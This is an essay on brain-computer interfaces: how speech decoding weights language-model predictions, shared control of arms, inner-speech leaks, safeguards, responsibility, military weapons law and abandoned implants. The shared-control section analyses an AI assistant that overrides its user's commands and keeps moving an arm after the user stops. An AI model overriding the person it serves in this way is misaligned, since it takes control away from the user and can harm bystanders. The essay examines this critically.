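Suppose a carer asks a paralysed woman whether to turn off the heater. She thinks aloud: "Turn it off? No." The words "no" and "now" differ only in the vowel. Her brain signals favour "no" by 3 to 1, but the language model favours "now" by 6 to 1, because "turn it off now" is a much more common sentence. The combined odds are 6/3, or 2 to 1, for "now". The screen shows "turn it off now", and the carer, who has no reason to doubt it, turns off the heater.

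Developers can reduce the language model's influence by raising its odds to a power, or weight, *w*:

odds of "now" over "no" = 6^*w* / 3

When the weight *w* is 1, the screen shows "now". Halving the weight replaces the factor of 6 with its square root, about 2.45. The brain signals then outweigh it by about 1.2 to 1, so the screen shows "no". The output changes at a weight of roughly 0.61.

A lower weight isn't always better, though. Suppose that the next evening she does mean "turn it off now", but electrical noise makes her signals favour "no" by the same 3 to 1. Now the full weight gives the right word and the half weight gives the wrong one. The numbers are identical on both evenings, so no single weight can get both right. A developer can only choose the weight that causes the fewest errors over many sentences. That choice is hardest on people who say unexpected things. (It doesn't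 silence them. One sentence from the man in Card and colleagues' study came out as "he was also creating a video game for killer whales", and he rated it mostly correct.)

In that study, most of the language-model processing took place after he stopped speaking. The software reran the decoding and a large language model rescored the candidate sentences, so a word he had already seen on the screen could change at the end. With the newest decoder, this final processing took a median of 1.8 seconds, of which the language models accounted for 1.6.

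He could adjust the cursor's speed and how easily it clicked, turn a profanity filter on or off, and spell out a word letter by letter. Card and colleagues don't list the language model's weight among the settings, and most users probably wouldn't want to adjust a number like that. It would be more useful to underline any word for which the language model's prediction outweighed the brain signals, and to show the alternative beside it. The woman with the heater would then see "now" underlined, with "no" beside it. The developer would have to underline sparingly, or users would soon ignore the marks.

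Shenderuk-Zhidkov and Hramov (2026), in *Large Language Models as a Semantic Interface and Ethical Mediator*, describe a more drastic version of this problem, which they call "agency erosion in translation". First the interface reduces a person's state of mind to a simple signal, such as agreement or refusal. Then a language model turns the signal into fluent text, using whatever words its training makes probable. The text may read well without reflecting what the person thinks. Their argument is conceptual and reports no experiment. It applies best to systems that would write a whole reply from a decoded yes or no. The man in Card and colleagues' study tries to say every word himself, which leaves much less for the language model to fill in.

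### Shared control of a cursor or an arm

Shared control means that the user's decoded command and an AI assistant's command jointly determine the output. The simplest way to combine them is a weighted average:

*u* = (1 − *a*) × user + *a* × assistant

Here *u* is the movement the device makes, and *a* is the assistant's share of control, from 0 to 1. A value of −1 means full speed left, and +1 means full speed right. If the user commands −1, the assistant commands +1 and *a* is 0.6, then *u* = 0.4 × (−1) + 0.6 × 1 = +0.2. The device moves slowly right although the user told it to go left.

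| User's command | Assistant's command | Movement when *a* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| +1 (right) | +1 (right) | +1: full speed to the right |
| −1 (left) | +1 (right) | +0.2: slowly to the right |
| 0 (stop) | +1 (right) | +0.6: still moving to the right |

When the user's and the assistant's commands agree, *a* doesn't affect the result, so a user whose assistant is usually right may not know how much control the assistant has. Once *a* exceeds 0.5, an assistant at full strength determines the direction whenever the two commands disagree, and the user can't override it by trying harder.

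The last row of the table is the most worrying. A user can stop an unassisted device by ceasing to send commands, but under this formula the arm keeps moving. A designer could avoid this by letting the assistant act only while the user is sending a command, and by halting the device when the user's and assistant's commands conflict for more than a moment.

There is still good reason to accept a large *a*, because the decoded command often isn't what the user meant. Suppose a scalp interface gets the direction right 70% of the time and the assistant, independently, gets it right 90% of the time. With *a* at 0.6 and both at full strength, the device always follows the assistant. In 100 movements, the assistant corrects 27 decoding errors and overrides 7 correct commands. Most users would accept that trade, at least for moving blocks around a table. But real errors are rarely independent. An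 assistant that infers the goal from the decoded movement will tend to be wrong when the decoder is.

Engineers divide control between user and device in many other ways. The review *A Comprehensive Review of Endogenous EEG-Based BCIs for Dynamic Device Control* found explicit shared control in 18 papers, or 27% of those it covered. The levels range from sensors that only pass information to the user to semi-autonomous devices. The main uses are emergency stops, obstacle avoidance and partly automatic navigation. An assistant that can only stop a wheelchair takes less control from its user than one that can steer it, but the wheelchair would be useless if it stopped at every narrow doorway.

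### What experiments with AI assistants have tested

Downey, Weiss and colleagues (2016) reported in *Blending of brain-machine interface and vision-guided autonomous robotics improves neuroprosthetic arm performance* that combining brain commands with a vision-guided robotic arm improved grasping. A later study, *Vision-aided brain–machine interface training system for robotic arm control*, varied the amount of assistance applied to 120 reaching movements decoded from scalp recordings. At the strongest setting, the arm's closest approach to the target improved by 57%. When one of the two blending settings was low, the algorithm made performance worse. However, the researchers inferred each target's location from the person's real hand movement, recorded by a finger sensor, so the algorithm had the right goal from the start, which an assistant in someone's kitchen would not.

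A better-known 2025 experiment required the AI to infer the user's goal. According to UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025), four people, three with no motor impairment and one paralysed from the waist down, wore EEG caps while software decoded their intended movements. An AI system with a camera followed the decoded movements and helped with two tasks. In one, they moved a cursor to eight targets and held it on each for at least half a second. In the other, they used a robotic arm to move four blocks to set positions.

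All participants worked faster with the AI assistant. The paralysed man took about six and a half minutes to move the blocks, a task he couldn't complete without it. In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis*, Eduardo Fernández, a bioengineer at Miguel Hernández University, said the man's cursor control was almost four times better with the AI. He called the study a preliminary proof of concept, with one patient, no control group and tasks that don't resemble daily life.

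Fernández also said that the assistance doesn't take control away from the user. The reported results can't establish that, because the experimenters set the targets and block positions, so participants had little occasion to want something the AI didn't expect. An assistant could score very well on speed and still fail to follow a user who did. To test the arm against Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition, the researchers could tell participants to change their minds halfway through a reach, or to put a block somewhere pointless, and count how often the arm follows them.

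Another approach lets the user choose the goal and leaves the movement to the robot. *An Augmented Reality Brain-Robot Interface for Generalist Robot Arm Manipulation* (Zhang, Dossa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines eye tracking, scalp recordings and an augmented-reality display. The user looks at an object to select it, then imagines a movement to trigger an action. Labels such as "Place" and "Use" appear over the scene. Eighteen healthy people used the system for drinking, opening a drawer and operating an oven, and gave it a usability score above 70 out of 100, which counts as good.

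This arrangement makes disagreement easier to see, because the user selects "Use" before the robot does anything. It also makes the user's control depend partly on the menu's options. A woman who wants to push the cup away or hand it to her daughter can do so only if the menu has a label for that. The usability score came from people who could have picked up the cup themselves, so it is weak evidence of what people who can't would tolerate.

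### Decoding speech that stays in the head

An interface for attempted speech is meant to decode only what the user tries to say. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025) found that this protects private thoughts less securely than intended. They studied four people with electrodes in the motor cortex, including the man from Card and colleagues' study.

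Inner speech produced a weaker version of the same brain activity as attempted speech. When three participants imagined saying sentences from a 50-word vocabulary, a decoder got between 14% and 33% of the words wrong in real time. For the two who also tried a 125,000-word vocabulary, the error rate was between 26% and 54%. The participants preferred inner speech because it took less effort and looked more natural. But a decoder trained only on attempted speech also decoded inner speech better than chance.

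The researchers then looked for inner speech that they hadn't asked for. In one experiment, a 68-year-old woman memorised three arrows, such as up, right, up, and then moved a joystick in those directions. While she waited to move, a classifier could partly decode the directions from activity in a speech area, presumably because she was repeating the words to herself. It couldn't when she memorised only one arrow or a drawing of three lines. Telling her to remember the arrows in words made them easier to decode than telling her to picture them.

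Two other participants silently counted coloured shapes on a crowded grid, and the decoded numbers tended to rise as they counted. A language model trained on ordinary text could have produced that pattern by itself, since "four" often follows "three". The researchers therefore used a model that treated each number independently, so the rise had to come from the brain signals.

Kunz and colleagues also asked these two participants to think about things like a favourite film quotation. For one of them, the decoder produced an average of 22 words during such verbal prompts and 6 when they told him to clear his mind. Most of the output was gibberish, with an occasional plausible phrase. They chose not to publish it because they couldn't tell whether it represented what the participants were thinking.

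A language model in a speech interface can turn noise into a plausible phrase, which people may take for the user's real thoughts. Rainey, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Brain Recording, Mind-Reading, and Neurotechnology*, argue that a device that can't really read minds still raises ethical problems, since other people may believe it can. They compare its user to a diarist who learns that someone else can read the diary and starts to write less candidly. Someone using a speech interface could likewise start to censor her thoughts if she suspected they might appear on the screen, even if they never did.

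Kunz and colleagues tested two safeguards. For the first, designed for devices that decode attempted speech, they trained a decoder on both attempted and inner speech but labelled all the inner speech as silence. This works because the two differ in the average level of brain activity as well as in strength, a difference the researchers call the "motor-intent" dimension. The retrained decoder stayed almost silent during inner speech and was about as accurate as before on attempted speech. They tested it only on recordings, not in live use.

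The second is for devices that decode inner speech on purpose. The software shows nothing unless the user first silently says a keyword, "chittychittybangbang", which the researchers chose because people rarely say it. One participant silently spoke 40 sentences twice, once with the keyword and once without. The system responded correctly in 79 of the 80 trials (98.75%).

This is impressive, but 40 trials without the keyword are too few to show that leaks would be rare in daily life. Even if none of the 40 had leaked, the true leak rate could be as high as about 7%. At that rate, someone who silently forms 1,000 sentences a day would see about 70 of them on the screen. The true rate is probably much lower because the keyword is so odd, but only a longer trial could show that.

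The language model's weighting of the keyword also affects how often private speech leaks. The researchers set the model to treat sentences with and without the keyword as equally likely, which matched their test, but in ordinary life most inner speech is private. If the probability that a sentence began with the keyword were set to one in 100, the brain signals would have to favour the keyword by more than 99 to 1 to unlock the output. This would reduce leaks, but the user would have to repeat herself more often.

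The keyword works more like the wake word on a smart speaker than the "mental password" people sometimes call it. It controls what the device says but, unlike a password, doesn't restrict who can access the signals. The software has to decode everything to notice the keyword, so anyone who controls the software could remove the check or store what comes before it.

For that, a user needs something like the privacy mode in Card and colleagues' system, in which the decoder kept working but saved no data. The man using the system could turn this mode on whenever he liked, and a red border around the screen reminded him that it was on.

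### Starting, confirming, correcting and stopping

These interfaces protect their users in four main ways, and each costs some speed or effort.

| Safeguard | Example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate activation | A silent keyword, or an on-screen button the user looks at to turn on the cursor | An extra step before each use, and failed attempts |
| Confirmation | The user reads a sentence before the synthetic voice speaks it | A pause in every exchange |
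| Correction | The user changes the wrong words | Time and fatigue, mostly for long or garbled sentences |
| Veto | A sideways eye movement stops a hand exoskeleton | Constant attention, and a slower machine |

Deliberate activation takes little effort when a user turns something on for an hour, but much more when she has to do it for every sentence. Card and colleagues' participant selected buttons by looking at them for between half a second and one second. He used one to start the cursor, which then stayed on. The speech decoder ran all the time and put words on the screen as he tried to say them. His approval determined whether the system spoke a sentence aloud, but anyone in the room could read the sentence before he approved it.

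The user produced about 412 sentences on an average day of use. If he confirmed each one with a one-second look, he would spend nearly seven minutes a day on confirmation, not counting the time to read. That seems reasonable for a man who used the system for hours and worked full-time with it. In a quick conversation, though, a pause of a second or two after each sentence is long enough for someone else to start talking.

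Correction takes more work, and the user did it selectively. In the 23,566 sentences he corrected, he changed about one word in eight, or 1.3 words per sentence. He left a larger number of "mostly correct" sentences unchanged. Leaving errors uncorrected is fine in small talk, but a device could ask for confirmation when a sentence contains a number, a drug name or a "no".

Confirmation suits speech because nobody can take back a sentence that others have heard. A user can't approve every centimetre of a reaching movement, but the movement takes time, so she can use a veto to interrupt it.

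*Feasibility and Safety of Bilateral Hybrid EEG/EOG Brain/Neural–Machine Interaction* tested a brain/neural–machine interface that controlled motorised hand supports. Healthy participants and people with tetraplegia closed the supports using brain signals recorded from the scalp, and stopped them with a short sideways eye movement. Starting took about two seconds on average in both groups. The researchers allowed two seconds for a safe stop.

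The stop command comes from the eyes, so noise in the scalp recording used to close the hand need not block it. However, the user has to keep watching, and an ordinary glance to the side might stop the hand unintentionally. Two seconds is also a long time to wait for a stop when another person is nearby. An arm moving at 10 centimetres a second travels 20 centimetres before it stops, so a designer who relies on this veto has to keep the arm slow or keep people out of its way.

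*Control of a commercially available vehicle by a tetraplegic human* (Zou, Gamez and colleagues, 2025) describes a participant in California who drove a Ford Mustang Mach-E through an obstacle course in Michigan, using a brain-controlled cursor for speed and direction. Because driving requires a faster stop, the final version added a separate "click" command that brought the car to a full stop. Using this version, he performed as well as a comparison group without paralysis when driving through a simulated town with traffic. A separate command is clearer than steering the cursor to zero. But the brake and the steering both depend on decoded brain signals, so they could fail together. On a public road, the car would also need to stop by itself when the signal drops out.

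Any veto decoded from brain signals has to balance missed stops against false ones. Card and colleagues' click decoder lets the user adjust a similar balance. The software registers a click only if the signal indicates one for a large enough part of a 70-millisecond window, and the man could raise or lower that threshold. He might want it high when he is about to send an email to his employer. For a veto, a few unnecessary stops are usually better than a missed one.

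### Who answers for a wrong output

Suppose the woman falls ill after the carer turns off the heater that was keeping her room warm overnight. Or suppose a robotic arm, with *a* at 0.6, knocks a cup of tea onto a visitor while its user is trying to pull the arm back. Someone has to be held responsible for the harm, but people disagree about who it should be.

The German survey by Jennifer Schmid and three colleagues found strong support for holding users responsible, though users themselves tend to resist this view when something goes wrong. According to *Understanding Technology, Changing the World*, respondents also thought that acts done through a BCI are still human acts, and Schmid and colleagues concluded that society needs coherent rules for assigning agency and responsibility.

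The evidence about users may be thin. *What is it like to use a BCI?* (Kögel, Jox and Friedrich, 2020) reports interviews with nine people who used BCIs for medical reasons, and two of its three authors later co-authored the survey. If that study is the basis for the contrast, the comparison is between a survey and nine interviews. Users' denials are also ambiguous. A user who says "I didn't do that" may be blaming the tool, as people readily do when something goes wrong, or may be right, since decoders do misread people and assistants do override them.

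Ethicists disagree about who is responsible for unintended actions made through a brain-computer interface (BCI). The review *Ethical aspects of brain computer interfaces* reports that some think a BCI is no different in principle from other technologies, so the law needs only small changes. Within this group, some would hold the user responsible even for unintended actions, as the law does with drivers, parents and dog owners, while others would treat an unintended action as a flaw in the device. The review also cites a survey in which most BCI researchers said that users are responsible for the actions and messages they produce. Researchers have a stake in this question, because the people who built the device may be held responsible when users are not.

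The car comparison works for an unassisted cursor that does roughly what its user commands. It doesn't fit the robotic arm, because a driver whose steering wheel turned the car the opposite way would have a strong defence. A dog is a better comparison for an assistant with some independence, because the owner chose the dog, has some idea of its habits and holds the lead. But a company can change an assistant's behaviour overnight by replacing its software, which a dog's breeder can't do. The comparison also assumes that the user can restrain the assistant, which in a BCI requires a working veto.

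It seems fairer to base responsibility on who had a real chance to prevent the harm. If the woman with the heater read "turn it off now" and told the device to speak it, she bears some responsibility, though less if she was exhausted or the text was hard to read. If the device spoke automatically, the developer who left out the confirmation step should be held responsible. The arm's user did everything she could by commanding it to move away, so the fault lies with whoever set *a* above 0.5 without giving her another way to stop it.

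Investigators could often establish this from a good log. If the device had stored the user's command, the assistant's command and the value of *a*, they could recalculate the movement with *a* set to zero. The arm would have moved at −1, away from the visitor. They could do the same with the heater by setting the language model's weight to zero, which gives "no". This recovers only the decoded signal, not what the user meant, but it separates the decoder's errors from the assistant's.

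Such a log would also record everything the user says, including conversations with her doctor or husband. Card and colleagues' system saved nothing in privacy mode, so there would be no record to examine after an accident. As a compromise, the device could store only the last few minutes, continually overwriting them unless the user chose to save them. She could then discard evidence against herself, but people who speak without a recorder running leave no recording either.

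Some prospective users worry that others might hold the device, rather than them, responsible for what they do or say. The review *Using brain-computer interfaces* reports this concern from a focus group and interviews with 15 people who had conventional deep brain stimulators and were asked about one they could control through a BCI. For someone who speaks through a decoder, being denied responsibility could be worse than being blamed. If she refuses an operation and her surgeon wonders whether the language model wrote the refusal, her words lose their authority, and the same applies to a compliment or a resignation letter.

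A visible confirmation step lets users show that they have read a sentence and stand by it. It also gives manufacturers an easy way to shift blame to users. A company could require approval for every sentence and cite that approval whenever something went wrong, even though most people would be approving sentences without reading them by the four-hundredth of the day.

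## Military brain-computer interfaces

Armed forces have funded research on brain-computer interfaces since the late twentieth century, partly in the hope that soldiers could use them to control drones and other weapons. In *Neurotechnology in the Military Domain*, a primer for UNIDIR, Mantellassi and Madziwa (2025) list controlling uncrewed vehicles among the most likely military uses. They add that the field is still at a very early stage and that much of the research is done in laboratories in a few countries.

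*Merging man and machine* (Koecke, 2025) uses meaningful human control to assess whether weapons fired through a brain-computer interface (BCI) would be lawful. It concludes that a soldier may fire a weapon through a BCI by a conscious decision, but that a weapon that fires on his brain's response to a target, before he is aware of it, would be unlawful however carefully he used it.

### Two ways to fire the same gun

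Koecke imagines a soldier with a brain implant who remotely operates an unmanned ground vehicle carrying a machine gun. In the active version, the soldier moves the vehicle's camera, chooses a target and fires by imagining pressing a button with his right hand.

In the reactive version, the operator looks for lawful targets in pictures of the vehicle's surroundings, which flash up every 200 to 500 milliseconds. His brain responds to a target about 250 to 500 milliseconds after he sees it. The computer detects the response and fires at once. He can disconnect from the system at any time, but he can't call back a shot his brain has already triggered.

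The reactive version is meant to be faster. Koecke writes that the brain spots a target much faster than any computer, but ordinary image-recognition software can process a picture in a few hundredths of a second. The soldier's advantage would have to be his experience and judgement, and it is doubtful how much of either he can use in a quarter of a second.

### What a weapons review has to establish

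Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires states to review any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" and determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". (The organisation Article 36, which helped start the debate on meaningful human control, is named after this provision.) The United States hasn't ratified the Protocol, but Koecke argues that the duty to review weapons is probably also customary law, which binds states that haven't joined a treaty.

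Because a machine gun is not new, Koecke first has to show that the review should cover the soldier's part in firing it. Koecke treats the soldier as part of the weapon system because this gun, unlike a rifle that anyone can pick up and use, fires only through his brain. The soldier nevertheless remains a combatant with a combatant's rights and duties. In *Cyborg Soldiers*, Lubell and Al-Khateeb (2022) also look at what a device does to its user. An implant that only monitors a soldier's health would need no review, but one that can also stimulate his brain to improve his performance might.

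The reviewers then have to ask whether a soldier using the weapon can follow two rules:

- **Distinction:** attackers may aim only at military objectives, which include enemy fighters and exclude civilians unless they are taking a direct part in the fighting.
- **Proportionality:** an attack is unlawful if the civilian harm it is likely to cause would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage expected.

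Koecke borrows an example from Noel Sharkey, a critic of autonomous weapons, to show how hard it can be to distinguish combatants from civilians. A man without a uniform fires a rifle near an army platoon. He looks like an attacker, but he has just shot a wolf that took one of his goats. A soldier using the active weapon might also mistake him for an attacker, but could hesitate and look around, whereas the reactive weapon would fire on the soldier's first impression.

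Proportionality is even harder, because the soldier has to weigh the target's importance against the danger to people nearby. A brain response showing that the soldier has spotted a target doesn't obviously include that comparison.

Lawyers disagree about whether a weapons review should consider proportionality. Koecke includes it, following guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross. Opponents cited by Koecke, including William Boothby, a retired air commodore who has written widely on weapons law, object that proportionality depends on the circumstances of each attack. If they are right, reviewers could reject the reactive gun only under the rule of distinction.

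### From autonomous weapons to the soldier's own brain

The Protocol doesn't mention meaningful human control. Koecke uses the phrase as shorthand for a person's ability to ensure that a weapon follows the law. In the debate on autonomous weapons, the question is whether people control a machine. Here it is whether the soldier controls his own subconscious, since that is what fires the gun. The argument has five steps:

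1. A soldier who intends to attack only lawful targets must be able to predict, with reasonable certainty, that the weapon will do so.
2. Tests might provide that certainty. He could respond to simulated scenes, review them consciously afterwards and count how often his two judgements agreed. If human control could end before deployment, a good score would be enough.
3. But the Protocol requires "constant care" to spare civilians and all feasible precautions in an attack. One feasible precaution is to let the same soldier decide consciously, and his subconscious can at best do equally well.
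4. The need for speed doesn't excuse him. A ban on reactive weapons would bind both sides, so neither would lose an advantage. A state also can't justify a weapon by pointing to a pace of fighting that its own choice of weapon created.
5. Tests are therefore not enough. The soldier must be on the loop, which here means able to supervise his own response and cancel the attack.

To see whether he can, Koecke applies a model that the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik developed by comparing earlier work on human control.

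| Element of control | What the soldier needs | Can he have it with the reactive gun? |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | An understanding of the mission, the system and the situations in which his responses go wrong | Yes, with briefing and simulation |
| Weaponeering | A choice about whether this weapon suits the situation | Yes, he can leave it off |
| Context control | The ability to adjust limits, such as the number of targets in a given time, and to abort an attack | Only in part: he can adjust the limits but can't abort a shot |

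Koecke concludes that the operator can't meaningfully control the weapon because he can't veto a shot. The weapon's normal use would breach the rules of distinction and proportionality, so it fails the review, while the active weapon passes.

The argument depends mostly on its third step, where Koecke asserts that the reactive weapon cannot follow the rules better than the active one. That seems likely, but researchers could test it, for instance by checking whether fear or anger sometimes makes a soldier's considered decisions worse than his immediate ones.

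The fourth step would still allow computers to make decisions, and Koecke accepts that an autonomous weapon might arguably take better precautions than people do. A state that wanted speed could therefore remove the soldier, and the resulting weapon might pass a review that the reactive gun fails.

Koecke acknowledges another possible objection, that the duty to take precautions may apply only to particular attacks. States could then lawfully develop and buy reactive weapons but would have to take constant care whenever they used them.

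### Does control require a conscious decision?

Gregor Noll, another legal scholar, gave a stricter answer in *Weaponising neurotechnology* (2014). He argued that the law of war presupposes that thinking takes place in a single human being and depends on language. In his view, weapons that spread thinking across people and machines undermine both assumptions, so no one can assess whether their future use would be lawful. Koecke replies that soldiers in the heat of combat don't debate the law with themselves either, and asks only that they be able to reconsider.

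Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition doesn't mention consciousness. A subconscious response could satisfy it if the response changed reliably with the facts that make a target lawful. The available evidence suggests that subconscious responses aren't that reliable. Koecke cites a 2017 US Army laboratory study in which participants had to respond to pictures of people with guns but not to pictures of people without them. Median error rates were between 5% and 12%, depending on the set-up.

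Those rates would be disastrous in a place with many civilians. Suppose the soldier sees 1,000 people, 20 of them armed, and misjudges 5% of each group. The gun would fire at 19 armed people and 49 unarmed ones. At 12%, it would fire at about 118 unarmed people. Real error rates might differ between the two groups, and soldiers who decide consciously also make mistakes. But the study's task was easier than the legal one, because someone carrying a gun, like the man who shot the wolf, may not be a lawful target.

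The objection to the reactive gun is that it responds to the wrong thing, or at least to too little, and this objection does not depend on a theory of consciousness.

A conscious decision isn't enough for control either. Lubell and Al-Khateeb describe a BCI through which an AI system could send a warning straight to a soldier's brain, like a comrade shouting "enemy to your left", and the soldier turns and fires. They think it unrealistic to expect him to question the warning, because the system is meant to make him react faster. Mantellassi and Madziwa add that he might not be able to tell the machine's input from his own thoughts. Koecke's approval of the active weapon is convincing for the simple version with a camera and an imagined button. An active weapon with an AI adviser would need a separate review, even if the soldier consciously chose every shot.

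### Trained reflexes

Defenders of the reactive gun could point out that armies already train soldiers to shoot before they have time to think, and that nobody considers a rifle unlawful for that reason.

A rifle differs from the reactive gun in two ways. A soldier with a rifle has to raise it, aim and pull the trigger, and he can hold back at any of these points. He can also take as long as he likes over a shot when he has the time, whereas the reactive gun makes every shot a reflex. A weapons review considers normal use, which for a rifle includes a great deal of waiting and watching.

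An army could perhaps use thousands of simulated scenes to train soldiers' brain responses to be as selective as a good marksman's shooting. This would answer much of the objection about errors, but the soldier would still have no chance to hold back. The argument therefore depends heavily on the veto.

### Adding a veto

*Human Control Is Essential to the Responsible Use of Military Neurotechnology* (Afina, 2019), an expert comment for the London think tank Chatham House, had already argued that users of military BCIs must have an "unconditional possibility to override" them. If an AI system suggests a response to incoming missiles, for example, users must be able to decide in time whether to carry it out. Afina was mainly worried about advice that machines give people, but the reactive gun would clearly violate the same requirement.

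Koecke's conclusion that reactive BCIs leave the soldier no veto applies to weapons that fire immediately, but not necessarily to all reactive weapons. Koecke reasons that the brain response comes before awareness. But if the gun waited a second before firing, the soldier could become aware of the target and cancel the shot, which would put him back on the loop.

The system would have to stop the stream of pictures during the one-second delay while the operator decided. Otherwise, with a new picture every 200 to 500 milliseconds, two to five more would appear before the delay ended. If the gun fired unless the operator objected, it could kill someone because he was briefly distracted.

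Requiring the operator to confirm each shot would be safer, but it would remove most of the reactive weapon's extra speed. His brain response would then only help him search, and he would fire by a conscious command, as with the active weapon. Lubell and Al-Khateeb describe American research programmes that used brain responses in a similar way, to analyse images and detect threats faster. Koecke's argument doesn't rule out such search aids.

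*Warfare at the speed of thought* (Gielas, 2025) mentions a signal that might work faster, the brain's quick and often unconscious response to seeing a mistake. Experimenters have used this response to correct robots. In a weapon, it could perhaps cancel a shot before the soldier knew that something was wrong. This wouldn't satisfy Koecke, since it would use one unconscious response to check another. The signal would also come too late to help if the soldier noticed the mistake only when the gun fired.

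The discussion so far concerns the last second before a shot. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Regan on AI-Enabled Weapons and the Law of War* (2026), Mitt Regan of Georgetown University calls that emphasis too narrow. Regan writes about AI-enabled weapons in general and argues that people, machines and institutional rules together produce the outcome. For the reactive gun, this suggests that commanders could exercise control earlier, perhaps by using it only against incoming drones over an empty stretch of sea. A review could approve only that use, because Article 36 refers to "some or all circumstances". Where civilians may be present, earlier planning can't replace a final check before firing, because commanders at headquarters don't know everything that is happening at the scene.

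### Liability, narrower bans and the soldier's own rights

If a gun that reacts to a soldier's brain signals kills a goatherd, it is unclear who has committed a crime. The soldier didn't decide to fire, but he did agree to connect his brain to a gun whose error rate he knew. Koecke leaves criminal liability for mental acts to later work. *Neurotechnology & the law* (Lloyd and Lambert, 2026) lists both this liability and command responsibility among the gaps in military law.

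Gielas suggests that a BCI that monitors stress and mental workload could help show whether a soldier acted deliberately. Its records might show that he was exhausted, which could shift some of the blame to the commander who kept him on duty. They would be much weaker evidence of his intentions than of his exhaustion, and they would expose much of his mental life to his employer.

Gielas prefers narrow prohibitions to a general ban on military BCIs, which could hold back medical devices. The precedent is a 1995 protocol that banned lasers designed to blind people before armies had adopted them. Gielas suggests that states could ban especially risky types of BCI, such as implants, or ban the direct control of weapons through a BCI. Gielas doesn't discuss Koecke's article, and neither rule separates active from reactive weapons as Koecke does. Banning direct control would stop both kinds, while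 banning implants would stop the active weapon but allow a reactive one that used a headset. The American programmes recorded their signals without surgery. A rule against firing on a brain response that the user can't cancel would fit Koecke's argument better.

States have not yet settled how meaningful human control applies to military brain-computer interfaces (BCIs). Mantellassi and Madziwa call the legal implications "theoretical for now" but think BCIs could complicate the United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons, where governments already disagree about how much human control is enough.

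Boothby has covered the subject at greater length. Boothby (2018), in *Synthetic Brain Technologies*, analysed what artificial brains and BCIs might mean for the law in peace and war, and later wrote a book, *The Law on Brain Technologies in Warfare*. *Still Human?* (2026), one of a series of online posts about the book, discusses BCIs and human rights law. Koecke leaves out human rights, although Article 36 requires reviewers to consider every rule of international law that binds their state.

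The omission matters because an active weapon could pass Koecke's test and still violate the rights of the soldier operating it. The test protects the people whom the soldier might shoot. It doesn't cover whether he was free to refuse the implant, whether the army may read his brain signals while he is off duty, or what happens to the device when he leaves the army.

### What carries over to civilian devices

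Part of the argument applies almost unchanged. A device shouldn't take an irreversible action based on a response that its user can't withhold. A reactive speller that picks the wrong letter does little harm, because the user can delete it. If the same signal approved a bank transfer or drove a wheelchair into the road, the user would need a chance to confirm or cancel first.

Under Kwik's three elements, a person with a speech interface should know when it tends to fail, be free to use another way to communicate in an important conversation, and be able to stop it. An adaptive brain stimulator would not meet the third element, read strictly, because nobody can abort a single adjustment.

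That shouldn't make the stimulator unacceptable, because Koecke's third step doesn't apply to it. The soldier could make the same decision consciously, only a little more slowly, whereas a patient can't consciously do what the stimulator does. The patient also agreed to the risk, unlike the man with the goats.

The rest depends on the law of war. Distinction, proportionality and the duty of constant care protect people from attack, and Article 36 doesn't require a company to review a speller. Koecke's analysis also covers only wars between states, so other law would govern a police force that wanted a reactive weapon. The EU AI Act, in turn, excludes systems used only for military purposes, so its duty of human oversight wouldn't protect the soldier.

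The same equipment can move between these bodies of law. GCSP's *The Brain as a Battlefield* (2026) warns that armed forces could repurpose medical and commercial neurotechnology. For example, a headset that lets a gamer select targets on a screen would need no weapons review until an army connected it to a gun. Its designers might already have left out the delay and the cancel command because a game didn't need them.

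## Updates, lost support and removal: what implant users ask for

A soldier who leaves the army with an implant depends on other people to keep it working, as does a patient whose trial has ended or whose supplier has closed. In November 2026, people who had taken part in implant trials published recommendations on how researchers should treat them, including after a trial. Two earlier cases help explain why they did. A company stopped supporting retinal implants that about 350 people had received, and a woman in Australia lost a seizure-warning implant that she wanted to keep.

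### What an off switch leaves out

Implant users often want to keep their devices running, but an off switch only lets them turn the devices off.

| Event | What the off switch does for her | What she would need |
|---|---|---|
| The company sends new software | Stops the device altogether | A way to decline and keep the old version |
| An external processor breaks | Nothing | A spare part and someone able to fit it |
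| An implanted battery wears out | At best, delays it | Surgery, and someone to pay for it |
| The company closes | Nothing | Another organisation with the parts, software and documents |
| The trial plan requires removal | Ends the use but leaves the implant in place | A real chance to refuse surgery, with support if she does |

*Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Xing, Zhang and Tu, 2026) treats the loss of a function as a safety problem when it risks clinically meaningful harm or leaves the user with no effective fallback. For someone who speaks through an implant, losing the ability to speak can therefore be a safety problem even if the hardware has caused no injury.

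### Second Sight's retinal implants

The American company Second Sight sold the Argus II, which gave blind people a limited form of artificial vision. A camera in the user's glasses sent images to a wearable processor, which controlled an implant on the retina.

Second Sight began phasing out its Argus II bionic eye in 2019, according to Fierce Biotech's *Second Sight's bionic eyes have gone obsolete while still implanted, report finds*. Ross Doerr received his implant that year, and in early 2020 he learned that he was eligible for software upgrades that could improve his vision further. After hearing troubling rumours, he rang his vision therapist. According to Strickland and Harris's *Their Bionic Eyes are now Obsolete and Unsupported* (2022), an IEEE Spectrum investigation, she told him that the company had just laid off her and her colleagues and that he wouldn't get the upgrades.

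The company made these decisions while it was running out of money. BBC's *Bionic eyes* reports that the company nearly went out of business in 2020 and later concentrated on a brain implant for artificial vision. It didn't tell its customers about its finances, according to *Patients with bionic eyes fear for sight as company discontinues technology*. They could keep using the Argus II until something broke. One user, Jeroen Perk, lost his artificial vision in November 2020 when his processor failed.

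Doerr told the radio programme Science Friday that people who use equipment for the disabled learn that "lifetime support means the life of the company making the promise".

After IEEE Spectrum contacted Second Sight, the company told users it would do its best to provide "virtual support". It had some spare processors and glasses but would no longer repair or replace implants. By February 2022 it was planning to merge with a maker of drug-delivery implants.

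The Argus II had FDA approval, so the problem was not limited to experimental devices. Better rules for ending trials would not have helped a customer like Doerr.

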